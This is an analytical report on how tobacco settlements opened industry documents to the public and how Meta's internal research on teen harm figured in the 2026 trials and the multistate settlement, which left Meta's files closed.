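In November 1998, the attorneys general of the 46 states that had not yet settled signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the major cigarette companies. The agreement includes a section on public access to documents (Idaho Attorney General, 2018).

Each of the original companies had 180 days to post online all the documents it had produced in the lawsuits brought by state attorneys general. It also had to post what it had produced in a list of other cases, along with deposition transcripts. Any new documents it produced in an American civil case about smoking and health had to be added, normally within 45 days. The companies had to build a searchable index and run the sites at their own expense until 30 June 2010.

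They could withhold anything they still claimed was privileged, a trade secret or confidential business information. This exception was generous because it depended on a company's claim rather than a judge's decision. The companies could also withhold anything that a court order kept sealed. The agreement banned them from conspiring with each other to suppress research on smoking and health, but it stated that they had no duty to do any research, so a company that stopped studying its cigarettes in 1999 would have had no new research to post.

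Judge Kessler's 2006 ruling extended the arrangement by ordering the companies to keep supplying the Minnesota depository (MPR News, *Tobacco companies must keep turning over documents to Minnesota*, 2006). The duty to disclose lasted until 2021 (UCSF Industry Documents Library, *litigation documents*). Under a 2011 agreement on carrying out the order, the companies were to pay $6.25 million to improve free online access through UCSF (Liss, *Justice Department Acts to Enforce Court Order Requiring Continued Disclosure*, 2011).

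### Searching and checking the San Francisco archive

UCSF built its tobacco archive with a 2001 gift from the American Legacy Foundation, a charity that the Master Settlement Agreement had set up with the tobacco companies' money. The library, which also includes papers from other industries, held 24.2 million documents totaling 136.5 million pages in May 2025, by Glantz's count.

Researchers usually search the documents by snowball sampling. They start with a broad term, read some of the results, and use the names and code words they find there for the next search, so two careful people could easily end up with different sets of documents. For *The Tobacco Industry and Pesticide Regulations*, the researchers began with "pesticide" and "crop protection agent", found nearly 300,000 documents, and narrowed them to about 2,000. For *Tobacco is "our industry and we must support it"*, a study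 of Zimbabwe, the researchers screened more than 5,000 documents and examined 45 closely.

It is easier to establish that a document is genuine than that its contents are true. Lawyers stamp each page with a serial number, called a Bates number, before handing it over, so readers can look up the same page. The companies produced most of the collection themselves under court rules and can hardly disown it. But the writer of a genuine memo may have been mistaken or boasting, so researchers compare the files with outside records. *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco*, by Lee and Collin, compares BAT's internal sales figures for China with official import data. The company had sold far more cigarettes there than legal imports could explain, which suggested large-scale smuggling.

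### What the documents changed

The clearest effect was on other lawsuits. Minnesota's lawyers copied the 1 or 2 percent of pages they thought would be most useful at trial, and every other state suing the industry received this "Minnesota Select" set. Later plaintiffs also used the companies' files. In *Bullock v. Philip Morris*, a Los Angeles jury awarded $28 billion in punitive damages, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. The judge later cut this to $28 million.

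The documents don't explain all of the industry's defeats. Mississippi, Florida and Texas had settled before the Supreme Court allowed the release of the 39,000 privileged documents. The plaintiffs had also changed from smokers to states suing over hospital bills, and a jury couldn't easily blame a state the way it could blame a smoker for smoking.

The link to regulation is less direct. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco products, and the law's findings cite Kessler's ruling, which drew heavily on the documents. But Congress had been debating tobacco for years and might have acted without them. Researchers have similar difficulty proving that the industry influenced regulation. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* found extensive coordination among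 company scientists, lawyers and executives, but concluded that the written record alone couldn't show that this had changed the Institute's report.

Scholars have used the files heavily. By the end of 2024, the UCSF Industry Documents Library had counted 1,209 publications that cite its documents, according to its *New Endo Documents Added; Juul Labs Collection reaches 4 million documents* (2025). Many deal with subjects that no plaintiff was suing over, such as pesticides and smuggling, which a narrower release of trial exhibits would probably have left out.

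### What is missing from the archive

The archive contains documents that lawyers requested and companies agreed or were forced to hand over. *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* notes that Japan Tobacco's files stayed closed because the company did not sign the 1998 agreement. Most of the documents in the Zimbabwe study dated from 1981 to 2000, so the researchers relied on news reports for later years. In Minnesota, the companies complained that the state had selected only incriminating documents. Gehan replied that the companies had produced nothing from their own files to show that the selection was unrepresentative.

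Other documents no longer exist. At a 1986 meeting about possible lawsuits, BAT's managers discussed destroying documents at its research centre. The chairman did not want the company to be seen starting a destruction policy just as litigation became likely. The managers settled on a "spring clean" of loose papers, which could include throwing out earlier drafts. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* calls its findings probably conservative because of such episodes. That seems right, since people rarely destroy documents that help them.

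The volume of documents can also hide the useful ones. Walburn recalls going through thousands of pages on tobacco beetles. Better software may help. UCSF Industry Documents Library's *March 2025 Updates* (2025) describes an AI research assistant that a team at Oxford built to query the library's fossil fuel documents.

The worst limitation of the disclosures was that they came so late. In 1960 a jury rejected a claim against R.J. Reynolds by the family of a smoker named Lartigue, and the appeals court later wrote that a manufacturer does not insure people "against the unknowable". The company already had a 1953 survey by one of its scientists, Claude Teague, who concluded that clinical data tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. Ciresi and colleagues are sure that documents like this would have changed the verdict, but they may be too confident, because Teague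 was reviewing other people's studies and the trial judge thought the jury simply doubted that smoking had caused this man's cancer. Still, the survey would have made it much harder for the company to argue that nobody could have known about the risk.

### Juul and Purdue

State lawyers have since asked for documents in settlements with other industries. North Carolina's $47.8 million settlement with Juul in 2021 required the e-cigarette maker to disclose internal emails, strategy documents and reports to investors, according to Price in *UNC Collaboration to Create Public Depository of Nearly 4 Million Documents*. UCSF began processing the files in December 2023 and had nearly finished by January 2025. A 2023 settlement with California and six other states added more files, and the library expects the Juul collection to reach about 7 million documents.

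This was far quicker than for tobacco, but archivists still took more than a year to redact personal information and post the files. Some had arrived as the loose contents of large ZIP archives. The library found these of little use without their original structure, so a settlement that requires the release of documents also needs to specify their format.

Lentacker helped draft the historians' brief that presented the tobacco agreement as a precedent for the opioid cases. Public attention was mostly on the money, but Purdue's proposed settlement also included the release of more than 30 million documents, more than UCSF's entire library held in early 2025. Massachusetts' attorney general expected them to go into the opioid archive that UCSF runs with Johns Hopkins University. Attention was again mostly on the money in Meta's deal with the states, which Hall (2026) covered in *Meta settlement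 brings questions about where and how to use the money*.

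## What did social media companies find out about their users, and how strong is the evidence?

Social media companies' researchers mostly asked people how they felt, because they had no equivalent to Philip Morris's experiments, which gave rats nicotine and counted how often they pressed a lever. Many of the surveys were large, and some of the answers alarmed the staff who collected them, but showing that a service caused the feelings usually takes an experiment. Meta began such an experiment in 2020 and stopped it after the pilot.

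Much of what outsiders know about this research comes from people with a reason to select the most damaging parts. Frances Haugen leaked the first large batch of studies in 2021. One of the fullest accounts since then is a brief that school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Google and Snap filed in November 2025 (posted by the law firm Lieff Cabraser, 2025). The districts' descriptions of Meta's research are allegations, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said they rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The Meta documents behind the brief were not public when it appeared, so readers could not check the quotations in context.

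### The Instagram surveys

In 2019 Instagram surveyed 2,503 users aged 13 to 17 and tried to make the sample representative. One in five said that Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Among those who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling started on Instagram. The figure was 24% for those who had felt they were not good enough, 10% for those who had felt down, sad or depressed, and 6% for those who had wanted to kill themselves.

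Each of these percentages covers only the teenagers who reported that feeling. Responding to the leak in September 2021, Meta pointed out that about 1% of everyone surveyed reported suicidal thoughts that they traced to Instagram. That is roughly 25 people, so a handful of careless answers would change the result noticeably. Meta's arithmetic was right, but 1% of Instagram's teenage users would still be a very large number of children.

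The most famous figure has the same problem. After a survey of 22,410 users, Instagram's researchers wrote on a slide that "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls". The figure covers only girls who already had a problem with body image, though many people took it to mean a third of all teenage girls. The girls could answer that Instagram made the problem better, worse or no different, and about a third said it made things worse. Another internal presentation words what looks like the same result more carefully, saying that 32% of teenage girls said Instagram "made them feel worse" at times when they already disliked their bodies.

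Meta also accused the press of quoting selectively. It said the survey had covered twelve difficult issues, such as loneliness and sadness, and that on every issue except body image, the girls who struggled were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Meta added that some of the leaked research relied on only 40 teenagers. These were fair corrections to the news coverage, but they don't refute the finding on body image. Girls who dislike their bodies may still need a warning about the app, even if it comforts lonely girls.

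Meta then published the slides with annotations that played down their conclusions, which infuriated the people who had written the slides. The researcher who wrote the teen survey said in a deposition that the notes made it "sound like I was just guessing", according to the Lieff Cabraser brief. Another employee understood why Meta had to "defend against the causal claim externally", but asked why it was so hard to take responsibility for users' bad experiences. The surveys did not prove that Instagram caused the harm, but they seem to have given Meta good reason to investigate whether it did.

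A survey of perceived harm can't establish whether Instagram made girls feel worse. To answer accurately, a girl would have to compare her life with one she hasn't lived, in which she didn't have the app but her friends perhaps did. She may blame Instagram for cruelty that began at school, or fail to notice that she is miserable because late-night scrolling keeps her from sleeping. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than 32%.

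Instagram surveyed more than 50,000 users about comparing their looks with other people's. Among teenage girls, 48% said they often or always did so on Instagram, and 34% felt a lot of or extreme pressure to look perfect there, compared with 23% of all users. With so many respondents, these are probably good estimates of how common these experiences are. But girls also compare their looks at school, and the survey had no group of girls without Instagram, so even a larger sample wouldn't show how much the app adds.

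The researchers were mostly trying to improve the product, and a survey can be enough for that. The Shorenstein Center team counted 70 distinct recommendations in the 19 internal studies from the Haugen leak. Project Daisy, the plan to hide like counts, was one attempt to reduce the stress the studies described, although internal documents suggest that Meta also hoped it would help the company's reputation.

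### Problematic use and bad experiences

Meta's researchers avoided the word "addiction" and studied "problematic use" instead. In 2018 they surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users and matched their answers with a month of data on their activity. They told Mark Zuckerberg that 55% had mild problematic use and 3.1% had severe problematic use. In a paper Meta released publicly, the researchers gave 3.1% as an upper bound for problematic use of any kind. The districts call this false. A researcher could reasonably decide that mild problems, which more than half of users reported, shouldn't count as problematic use, but calling 3.1% an upper bound without mentioning the 55% is much harder to defend.

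A year later the researchers revised the questions and surveyed 42,000 people in several countries. They counted people as having a problem if they very often or always felt guilty about their use or unable to control it, and if it harmed their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity just as often. 12.5% met this definition. Because the questions and the countries had both changed, the rise from 3.1% doesn't mean that Facebook became four times as addictive in a year. The figure depends heavily on the definition, and Meta chose both the definition and which figure to publish. According to the districts, it never released the 12.5% figure.

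In 2023 Meta began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. In the early results, 37% reported paying little attention to how they used Instagram, and 28% had trouble limiting their use. Parental supervision made no measurable difference to either. A study that returns to the same people can show whether trouble with self-control comes before or after low mood, which a single survey can't do. The districts quote only early percentages, so the study's most useful results may still be unknown.

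Surveys are more reliable when they ask about events. In 2021, Instagram's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework survey asked users what had happened to them in the previous seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned as a consultant, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in that week. A child can report that a stranger sent her a sexual message without having to work out cause and effect. She may misremember the date, and children with bad experiences may be more likely to respond, but such errors would have to be very large for the problem to be small.

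Meta replied that such surveys measure users' perceptions. The statistic Meta usually publishes, prevalence, estimates how often people view content that breaks its rules, and is much lower. Both measures can be accurate, because an advance can be unwanted without breaking a rule, and one message among thousands of harmless posts barely affects prevalence. The survey is more informative for a parent deciding whether to allow the app.

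### TikTok's documents

In October 2024 Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok, and reporters found that they could read the redacted passages of the complaint by copying the text into another document. The passages quoted TikTok employees and internal research. Some of the same material appears in the districts' brief, including the statement that "compulsive usage correlates with a slew of negative mental" effects.

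Anxious teenagers may simply watch more videos, so the correlation doesn't show that the videos made them anxious. The Kentucky complaint also alleged that TikTok had found that it took 260 videos to form a habit. If that number came from viewing records, it has the same weakness, because people who watch 260 videos have already shown that they like the app.

The strongest evidence in the complaint concerned a safety prompt that TikTok showed teenagers after they had used the app for an hour. According to the complaint, the company's own tests showed that average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107. That is good evidence that the prompt hardly changed how long teenagers spent on the app, because TikTok measured the time directly instead of relying on teenagers' own estimates. It doesn't show whether 107 minutes a day is harmful. TikTok said that the complaint used misleading quotes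 and took outdated documents out of context. Outsiders have seen far less of TikTok's research than of Meta's, so they can't tell whether TikTok found less harm, studied it less, or had fewer documents leaked.

### Project Mercury

Meta designed Project Mercury in late 2019 to get past the limits of surveys. It planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group carried on as usual, and to combine surveys with its own logs and data from people's smartphones. Random assignment should make the two groups much alike at the start, in mood, family troubles and other respects, so a later difference between them points to quitting as the cause. Staff described the project as one of Meta's first causal studies of Facebook's effect on people's lives, and considered the design "of much higher quality" than outside research.

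In the pilot, people gave up Facebook for only a week. They said they felt better afterwards and compared themselves with others less, but the districts don't say how many people took part or how large the improvement was.

Meta called off the rest of the project. Staff wrote internally that participants' answers reflected "the existing media narrative around the company". Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025) reports that Stone later made the same argument in public. He said the pilot had found only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better after quitting. According to Stone, Meta used the pilot to test whether the study's design could overcome such "expectation effects", and ended the study because it didn't.

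An expectation effect is a change caused by what people believe a treatment will do, rather than by the treatment itself. Drug trials deal with this by giving the comparison group a dummy pill, so that both groups expect the same thing. Studies that ask people to take a break from Facebook can't do this, because participants know whether they are using it. By 2020 Americans had been reading for years that Facebook was bad for them, and someone who believed this might feel relieved to quit, or might just give the answer they thought was expected.

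Not everyone at Meta accepted this explanation. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, asked whether it was "really possible to claim" that media conditioning explained all of the effect. An unnamed researcher insisted that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Neither gives a statistical argument in the lines the districts quote, but Clegg's question is a good one. Expectations probably explain some of the improvement, but Meta's case requires them to explain nearly all of it. Meta could test this by measuring people's expectations before they quit and checking whether those who expected no benefit also improved. Stone's description suggests that Meta had such data, but the districts say it never published the results, so outsiders can't check his account.

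A disappointing pilot is also usually a reason to redesign a study, though Meta may have decided that no redesign would fix this problem. One employee foresaw how the decision would look if the results leaked, and compared it to tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves". The comparison makes Meta's evidence seem stronger than it was, since Meta had a one-week pilot while Philip Morris had years of animal experiments.

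Supporters of the lawsuits sometimes overstate the evidence too. After Babel's catalogue of Meta's internal research calls Mercury the most incriminating study it lists, and reports that Meta's researchers concluded that social media harms mental health. But in the messages in the brief, one researcher claimed only a causal effect on social comparison, and others at the company thought the result was an artefact.

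The districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked the company whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and it answered "No". The Mercury pilot doesn't clearly contradict this, since the senators asked about teenage girls and about a correlation. The 2019 surveys are more relevant. They couldn't have answered the question properly either, but a candid reply would have mentioned them.

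### Independent deactivation experiments

Outside researchers have run the sort of experiment that Meta abandoned. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. People who quit watched more television alone and saw more of their friends and family. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much people differ from one another). They also used Facebook much less after the payments ended, which is hard to explain as a wish to please the researchers.

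The experiment had 1,661 participants. Two of its economists later joined a much larger one, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes it. All the participants were American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. The researchers randomly chose 27% and offered them $150 to stay off the service for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. Everyone else got $25 to stay off for only the first week. Just after the election, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

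Compared with the one-week group, people who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of the three feelings. For Instagram the figure was 0.041. The Facebook result is very unlikely to be chance. The Instagram result looks significant on its own, but it missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance once they corrected for testing 61 outcomes.

These effects are small. If moods follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who left Facebook for six weeks would be in a better mood than a randomly chosen person who left for one week about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if the longer break made no difference. Allcott and Gentzkow (2025), in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, equate the result to about 4% of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". They estimate that quitting helps about a fifth as much as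 an average psychological intervention, such as mindfulness training or cognitive behavioural therapy. That is a reasonable benefit for the small effort of deleting an app, but much less than the public debate about social media would lead most people to expect.

Allcott and colleagues paid the comparison group to quit for a week partly to address Meta's objection to Mercury. Everyone in the experiment had signed up to leave a social network, so the two groups' expectations should have been more alike than in a simple comparison of quitters with non-quitters. People who give up Facebook for six weeks may still expect more benefit than people who give it up for one, and the researchers admit they can't rule out that expectations influenced the answers. They also found that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect. A general belief that social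 media is bad for you wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, but the researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The experiment was not fully independent of Meta. Eight of the 27 co-authors worked for the company, according to Reason (2025), which argues that the experiment found little evidence of harm. Meta also drew the sample and switched off the accounts. But the academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. This was a much better arrangement than a pilot that Meta alone could cancel.

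Two features of the design could make the measured effect smaller than the harm that worries parents. People who left Instagram spent all of the time they saved on other smartphone apps, so the experiment compared Instagram with other apps, not with time away from the phone. Participants also quit while their friends stayed. A school class that quit together might benefit more, because nobody would be missing their friends' conversations. On the other hand, the experiment ran in the weeks before a presidential election, when being online is unusually stressful, so quitting might help less at other times.

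An average can also hide very different experiences. An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everybody felt slightly better, or that 3% of people improved a great deal, by two standard deviations, and the rest didn't change. Meta's researchers classed about the same share of American Facebook users as having severe problematic use. There is no evidence that the benefit is concentrated in that group, but a company that could link its survey answers to its logs was well placed to check. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that average effects of deactivation are too broad for technologists and regulators to act on, because they don't show whether the harm comes from like counts, late-night notifications or strangers' messages.

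### How far the inside and outside evidence agree

Experiments inside and outside the company both found that people who stop using Facebook for a while say they feel somewhat better. Stone called the Mercury result "a confirmation of other public research", by which he meant that all these studies share the same flaw. But the 2025 experiment partly corrected that flaw and still found an effect, which makes it less likely that Mercury's result came only from participants' expectations.

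The internal research and the outside experiment agree less clearly about young women and Instagram. In internal surveys, teenage girls reported more pressure over their looks than other users did, and the outside experiment found its largest Instagram effect among women aged 18 to 24. These results are consistent, but the first rests on perceptions and the second on an unplanned subgroup analysis of adults. The best evidence about cause comes from adults, while nearly all of the evidence about teenagers is self-reported. Correlations may not fill that gap reliably. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from the experimental ones in unpredictable directions.

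Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that social media is not reasonably safe for children and that the harm is large enough to show up across whole populations. The internal research supports the first claim well, mainly through reports of sexual advances and bullying, which don't depend on a theory of depression. It supports the second claim much less. For 18- to 24-year-olds, the benefit of quitting Instagram was about a sixth of the rise in psychological distress in that age group between 2008 and 2022. That is enough to matter, but it leaves most of the rise unexplained, and five extra weeks without one app is a poor guide to the effects of growing up with several.

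Meta could have narrowed this gap years ago by running a longer experiment that included teenagers, with their parents' consent. Some of its researchers evidently wanted to do this kind of work. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told the Senate in written answers that company lawyers had ruled out entire studies because having the data would be "risky" for Meta (Sattizahn, 2025).

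## What happened when juries and attorneys general used Meta's own research?

The trials of 2026 suggest that Meta's lawyers were right if they thought research on its users was risky to have. In March, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles saw internal documents and found against the company on consecutive days. In August, Meta settled with most of the country's attorneys general in the second week of a third trial.

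The research was more useful for deception claims than for injury claims. A state that sues for deception compares what Meta told the public with what Meta knew, so a survey of unhappy teenagers can help the state even if it doesn't show why they were unhappy. A user who sues over an injury also has to show that the service caused it.

### How the plaintiffs got past Section 230

Because Section 230 covers what users post, the plaintiffs needed a claim about Meta's own conduct to get as far as discovery.

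Suppose a girl with an eating disorder sees hundreds of videos about dieting. If her parents sue Meta for showing her the videos, Section 230 probably protects the company. A suit over the endless feed and the notifications that wake her at night is instead about features that Meta built. A deception claim is simpler still, because Meta itself wrote the statements about safety.

Courts had accepted a version of this argument before. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast the user was moving. Their sons had died in a high-speed car crash, and the parents said the filter encouraged speeding, a danger that didn't depend on what anyone posted.

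A social media feed is harder to separate from its posts, because the posts are what people scroll to see. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing the consolidated cases in Oakland, California, considered the features one by one in 2023. She let the plaintiffs pursue claims about weak parental controls and age checks, but held that Section 230 protected the algorithms that recommend posts. In the New Mexico and Los Angeles cases, Meta argued that it was a passive conduit for other people's content, but the courts let claims about design and deception proceed. Stanford Law School's commentary on the verdicts lists endless scrolling and unpredictably timed notifications among the alleged defects.

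The choice of claim also affected which documents the plaintiffs could get. The relevant files in a case about endless scrolling include Meta's studies of why teenagers find it hard to stop, whereas those in a case about particular videos would mostly concern the videos themselves. The Stanford commentary concludes that the plaintiffs won both cases through discovery. That probably overstates discovery's role in New Mexico, where some of the evidence came from the state's own investigators.

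### The New Mexico verdict

Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, accused Meta of misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. He argued that Meta had deliberately designed its platforms to addict young users and had connected them with predators. Jurors saw internal Meta documents and learned that the company had disregarded warnings from employees. They also heard about Operation MetaPhile, an undercover investigation in which state agents posed as children online.

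Undercover accounts and employee warnings complement each other as evidence. An undercover account can show that adults approach children on Instagram, but not whether Meta knew. An employee's warning shows that somebody at Meta knew, though the company could dismiss it as one worried person's opinion if nobody outside had seen the problem.

On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The law allows up to $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations.

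The verdict is weak evidence on whether Instagram makes teenagers depressed, because the jury did not have to decide that question to find that Meta had misled consumers. It is better evidence of how jurors react when a company has reassured parents and ignored its own staff. Torrez had chosen a subject on which Meta's research was fairly strong, since users in the Instagram survey of unwanted sexual advances reported events instead of moods.

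The case then moved to abatement, or paying to reduce a continuing harm. In August a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay for a $567 million fund to reduce harms to young people, one and a half times the amount of the penalties.

### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, known in court as K.G.M., was a young woman who said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Her case was a bellwether trial for similar cases in California's state courts. On 25 March the jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms, and that the design had caused addiction and harmed her mental health. It awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, making Meta's share $4.2 million.

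The jurors saw evidence about what the companies knew and what they chose to build. In a negligence case, such evidence helps show that the danger was foreseeable. It matters even more for punitive damages, which made up half the award, because California allows them only with clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Carelessness isn't enough, so a plaintiff without internal documents would usually struggle to win punitive damages.

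The documents were less useful for showing what had happened to K.G.M. Meta's lawyers argued that her difficulties began before she used social media, and a survey of thousands of other teenagers can't show whether that's true, so the jurors had to rely on evidence about her own life. Their verdict is compatible with the small average effects in the deactivation experiments, because a service that barely affects most people could still seriously harm a few. The jury could also have been wrong about her, since nobody can observe how she would have grown up without the apps.

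The trial judge refused Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the company is challenging the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

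Meta can easily afford $4.2 million, but thousands of other people and school districts have sued. If a thousand plaintiffs each won $6 million, as K.G.M. did, the awards would total $6 billion.

### The states' trial in Oakland

The states had sued Meta in federal court in October 2023. According to the parties' *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states alleged that Meta had repeatedly misled the public about the dangers of its platforms, ignored the risks to young people's health, and collected the data of children under 13 in violation of a federal privacy law. Meta disputed the claims and said its actions had always been reasonable and lawful.

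Meta's research was central to the deception claim. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's summary, the states alleged that Meta designed Instagram's features to addict children while "internally documenting" the resulting harm to their mental health. The more carefully Meta had studied the harm, the stronger this argument became. A defence lawyer could reply that responsible companies study risks and that the surveys didn't prove causation, but the states could still use the surveys to contradict a public assurance that Meta knew of no problem.

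The trial opened on 18 August with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey as the test plaintiffs. Arturo Béjar, the former engineering director who had told the Senate about the survey of unwanted advances, testified in the first week. The trial was expected to last through October and include testimony from Mark Zuckerberg, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). But the two sides announced a settlement on 26 August.

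James Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributed the settlement to the "devastating evidence" emerging at the trial and a bill pending in California. He may be right, but the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, and Meta had already lost twice in March. Nobody outside the talks can say how much the documents raised the settlement amount.

The settlement also meant that no jury or judge decided whether the research proved the states' case. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Kessler's 2006 ruling detailed what the cigarette companies knew and when, but the Oakland case produced no similar findings.

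### What Meta agreed to pay and change

The agreement covers far more states than the lawsuit did. Twenty-nine states signed the motion in Oakland, but the agreement includes four dozen, plus the District of Columbia and three territories, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026). Texas made a separate agreement, which brings the potential total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

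Meta must pay the multistate group at least $12.1 billion, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta owes the other $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent restrictions for teenagers and take on comparable payments. The restrictions could come from their own settlements, new laws or verified voluntary compliance. If that happened, Meta would also block teenagers for longer at night and lower their daily limit. The condition could fail again if a new app attracted at least five million teenagers for half an hour a day over four months.

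This arrangement suits Meta, which doesn't want to send its teenage users to TikTok. On the day of the settlement, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures and said the protections would be truly effective only if they did. The 2020 deactivation experiment provides some evidence for that, since adults who left Instagram turned to other apps. The condition also gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

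Several of the changes address problems that Meta's researchers had found years earlier. Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default, which is close to what Project Daisy had proposed. It must also offer a chronological feed and bar certain filters that imitate cosmetic procedures. Teenagers also get default daily limits and a block on overnight use, which, according to the California Attorney General's Office, only a parent can lift.

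Other terms look weaker given the companies' own findings. The settlement requires more tools for parents, but Meta's own research allegedly found that parental supervision made no measurable difference to whether teenagers had trouble limiting their use. Meetali Jain, who directs the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law, similarly objected that the deal relies too heavily on parents instead of changing the design. Meta must also show "productive pause" prompts, but TikTok's tests of a comparable prompt allegedly found that it hardly changed daily use. The default limits are more promising because teenagers can't dismiss them with a tap.

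Endless scrolling, one of the main defects alleged in the March trials, remains. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that the settlement doesn't address it.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on the day the parties filed it. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* reports that the agreement imposes obligations for ten years. In return, the attorneys general gave up certain privacy claims over the children's data that Meta needs to build a system for recognising users under 13.

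### Meta's files stayed closed

The settlement doesn't appear to open Meta's past research to the public. The joint motion lists the main terms as time limits, age checks, parental tools and payments, and contains no mention of releasing documents. Bansal and Hendrix describe the accountability terms in detail and also don't mention a public archive. An independent auditor will have access to internal documents, but only to check whether Meta is complying.

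The tobacco settlements were much better in this respect because they opened the companies' files to the public in depositories and online. In 2000, a researcher could search those files for what Philip Morris had found out about nicotine. Researchers who want to know what Meta has found out about Instagram still depend on leaks, trial exhibits and whatever judges agree to unseal.

The deal's timing made this worse. Minnesota settled just before its case went to the jury, after the state had put its evidence on the public record. The Oakland trial ended in its second week, so jurors never saw the exhibits lawyers would have introduced through October, and Zuckerberg never had to explain them there.

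The states may have had good reasons to put other terms first. Meta could change Instagram within months, whereas no settlement could have made a cigarette safe, so the states had more to gain from product changes than in 1998. They also knew other plaintiffs already had many of the documents through discovery in the same consolidated litigation. But those plaintiffs' lawyers must obey the protective order, and a psychologist who wants to reanalyse a survey has no access.

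The law on consent judgments did not correct this. A judge asks whether an agreement is fair, reasonable and equitable and whether it violates the law or public policy. An agreement can pass that test even if the public learns nothing new from it.

### Was it a "Big Tobacco moment"?

State officials called the settlement the biggest consumer protection win since the tobacco settlements of the 1990s, according to News From The States. In both the Meta and tobacco cases, all or nearly all the states settled, the companies' own research was part of the evidence, and the companies paid billions without admitting wrongdoing. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who now criticizes the company, thought the deal might become close to a national standard if TikTok, YouTube and Snap came under the same rules.

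Others were more cautious. Béjar said parents and officials shouldn't take the agreement as an "all clear", and that someone independent of Meta needs to measure the harm young people experience. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, thought Meta might succeed in pushing the industry towards stricter age checks and controls. But he said its attempt to "stop the bleeding" from the other lawsuits wouldn't work.

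Meta's payments are smaller than the comparison with tobacco suggests. Under the 1998 agreement, the cigarette companies were expected to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, or more than $8 billion a year. Meta will pay at most $17.1 billion over ten years, about a fifth as much per year even before adjusting for inflation, although it is only one company.

The scientific evidence is also weaker for social media than it was for tobacco. By 1998 nobody serious doubted that smoking killed people, whereas the best experiments on social media show small average effects in adults and leave the effects on teenagers uncertain. The tobacco comparison better fits the allegation that Meta hid what it knew, but the public could check what tobacco companies had hidden only because the settlements made their files public. Without a similar release from Meta, people will probably still be arguing in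 ten years about what its researchers found.

King said the settlement puts AI developers on notice that they won't have five to seven years to "drag out" a strategy for children and teenagers.

### Other settlements and the trials still to come

The August agreement left the lawsuits by individuals and school districts in place, and Meta has settled some of them one at a time. In May it settled the first school district case due for trial, brought by a district in Kentucky. Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reports that YouTube, Snap and TikTok had already settled with the same district. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of the technology companies, pointed out that the defendants had picked this case to go first and accused them of running away from it. Settling a case is often cheaper than trying it, but it also keeps that case's evidence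 from a jury.

In October, Meta also settled in the middle of a trial with a teenager who blamed Instagram and Facebook for harming her mental health, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

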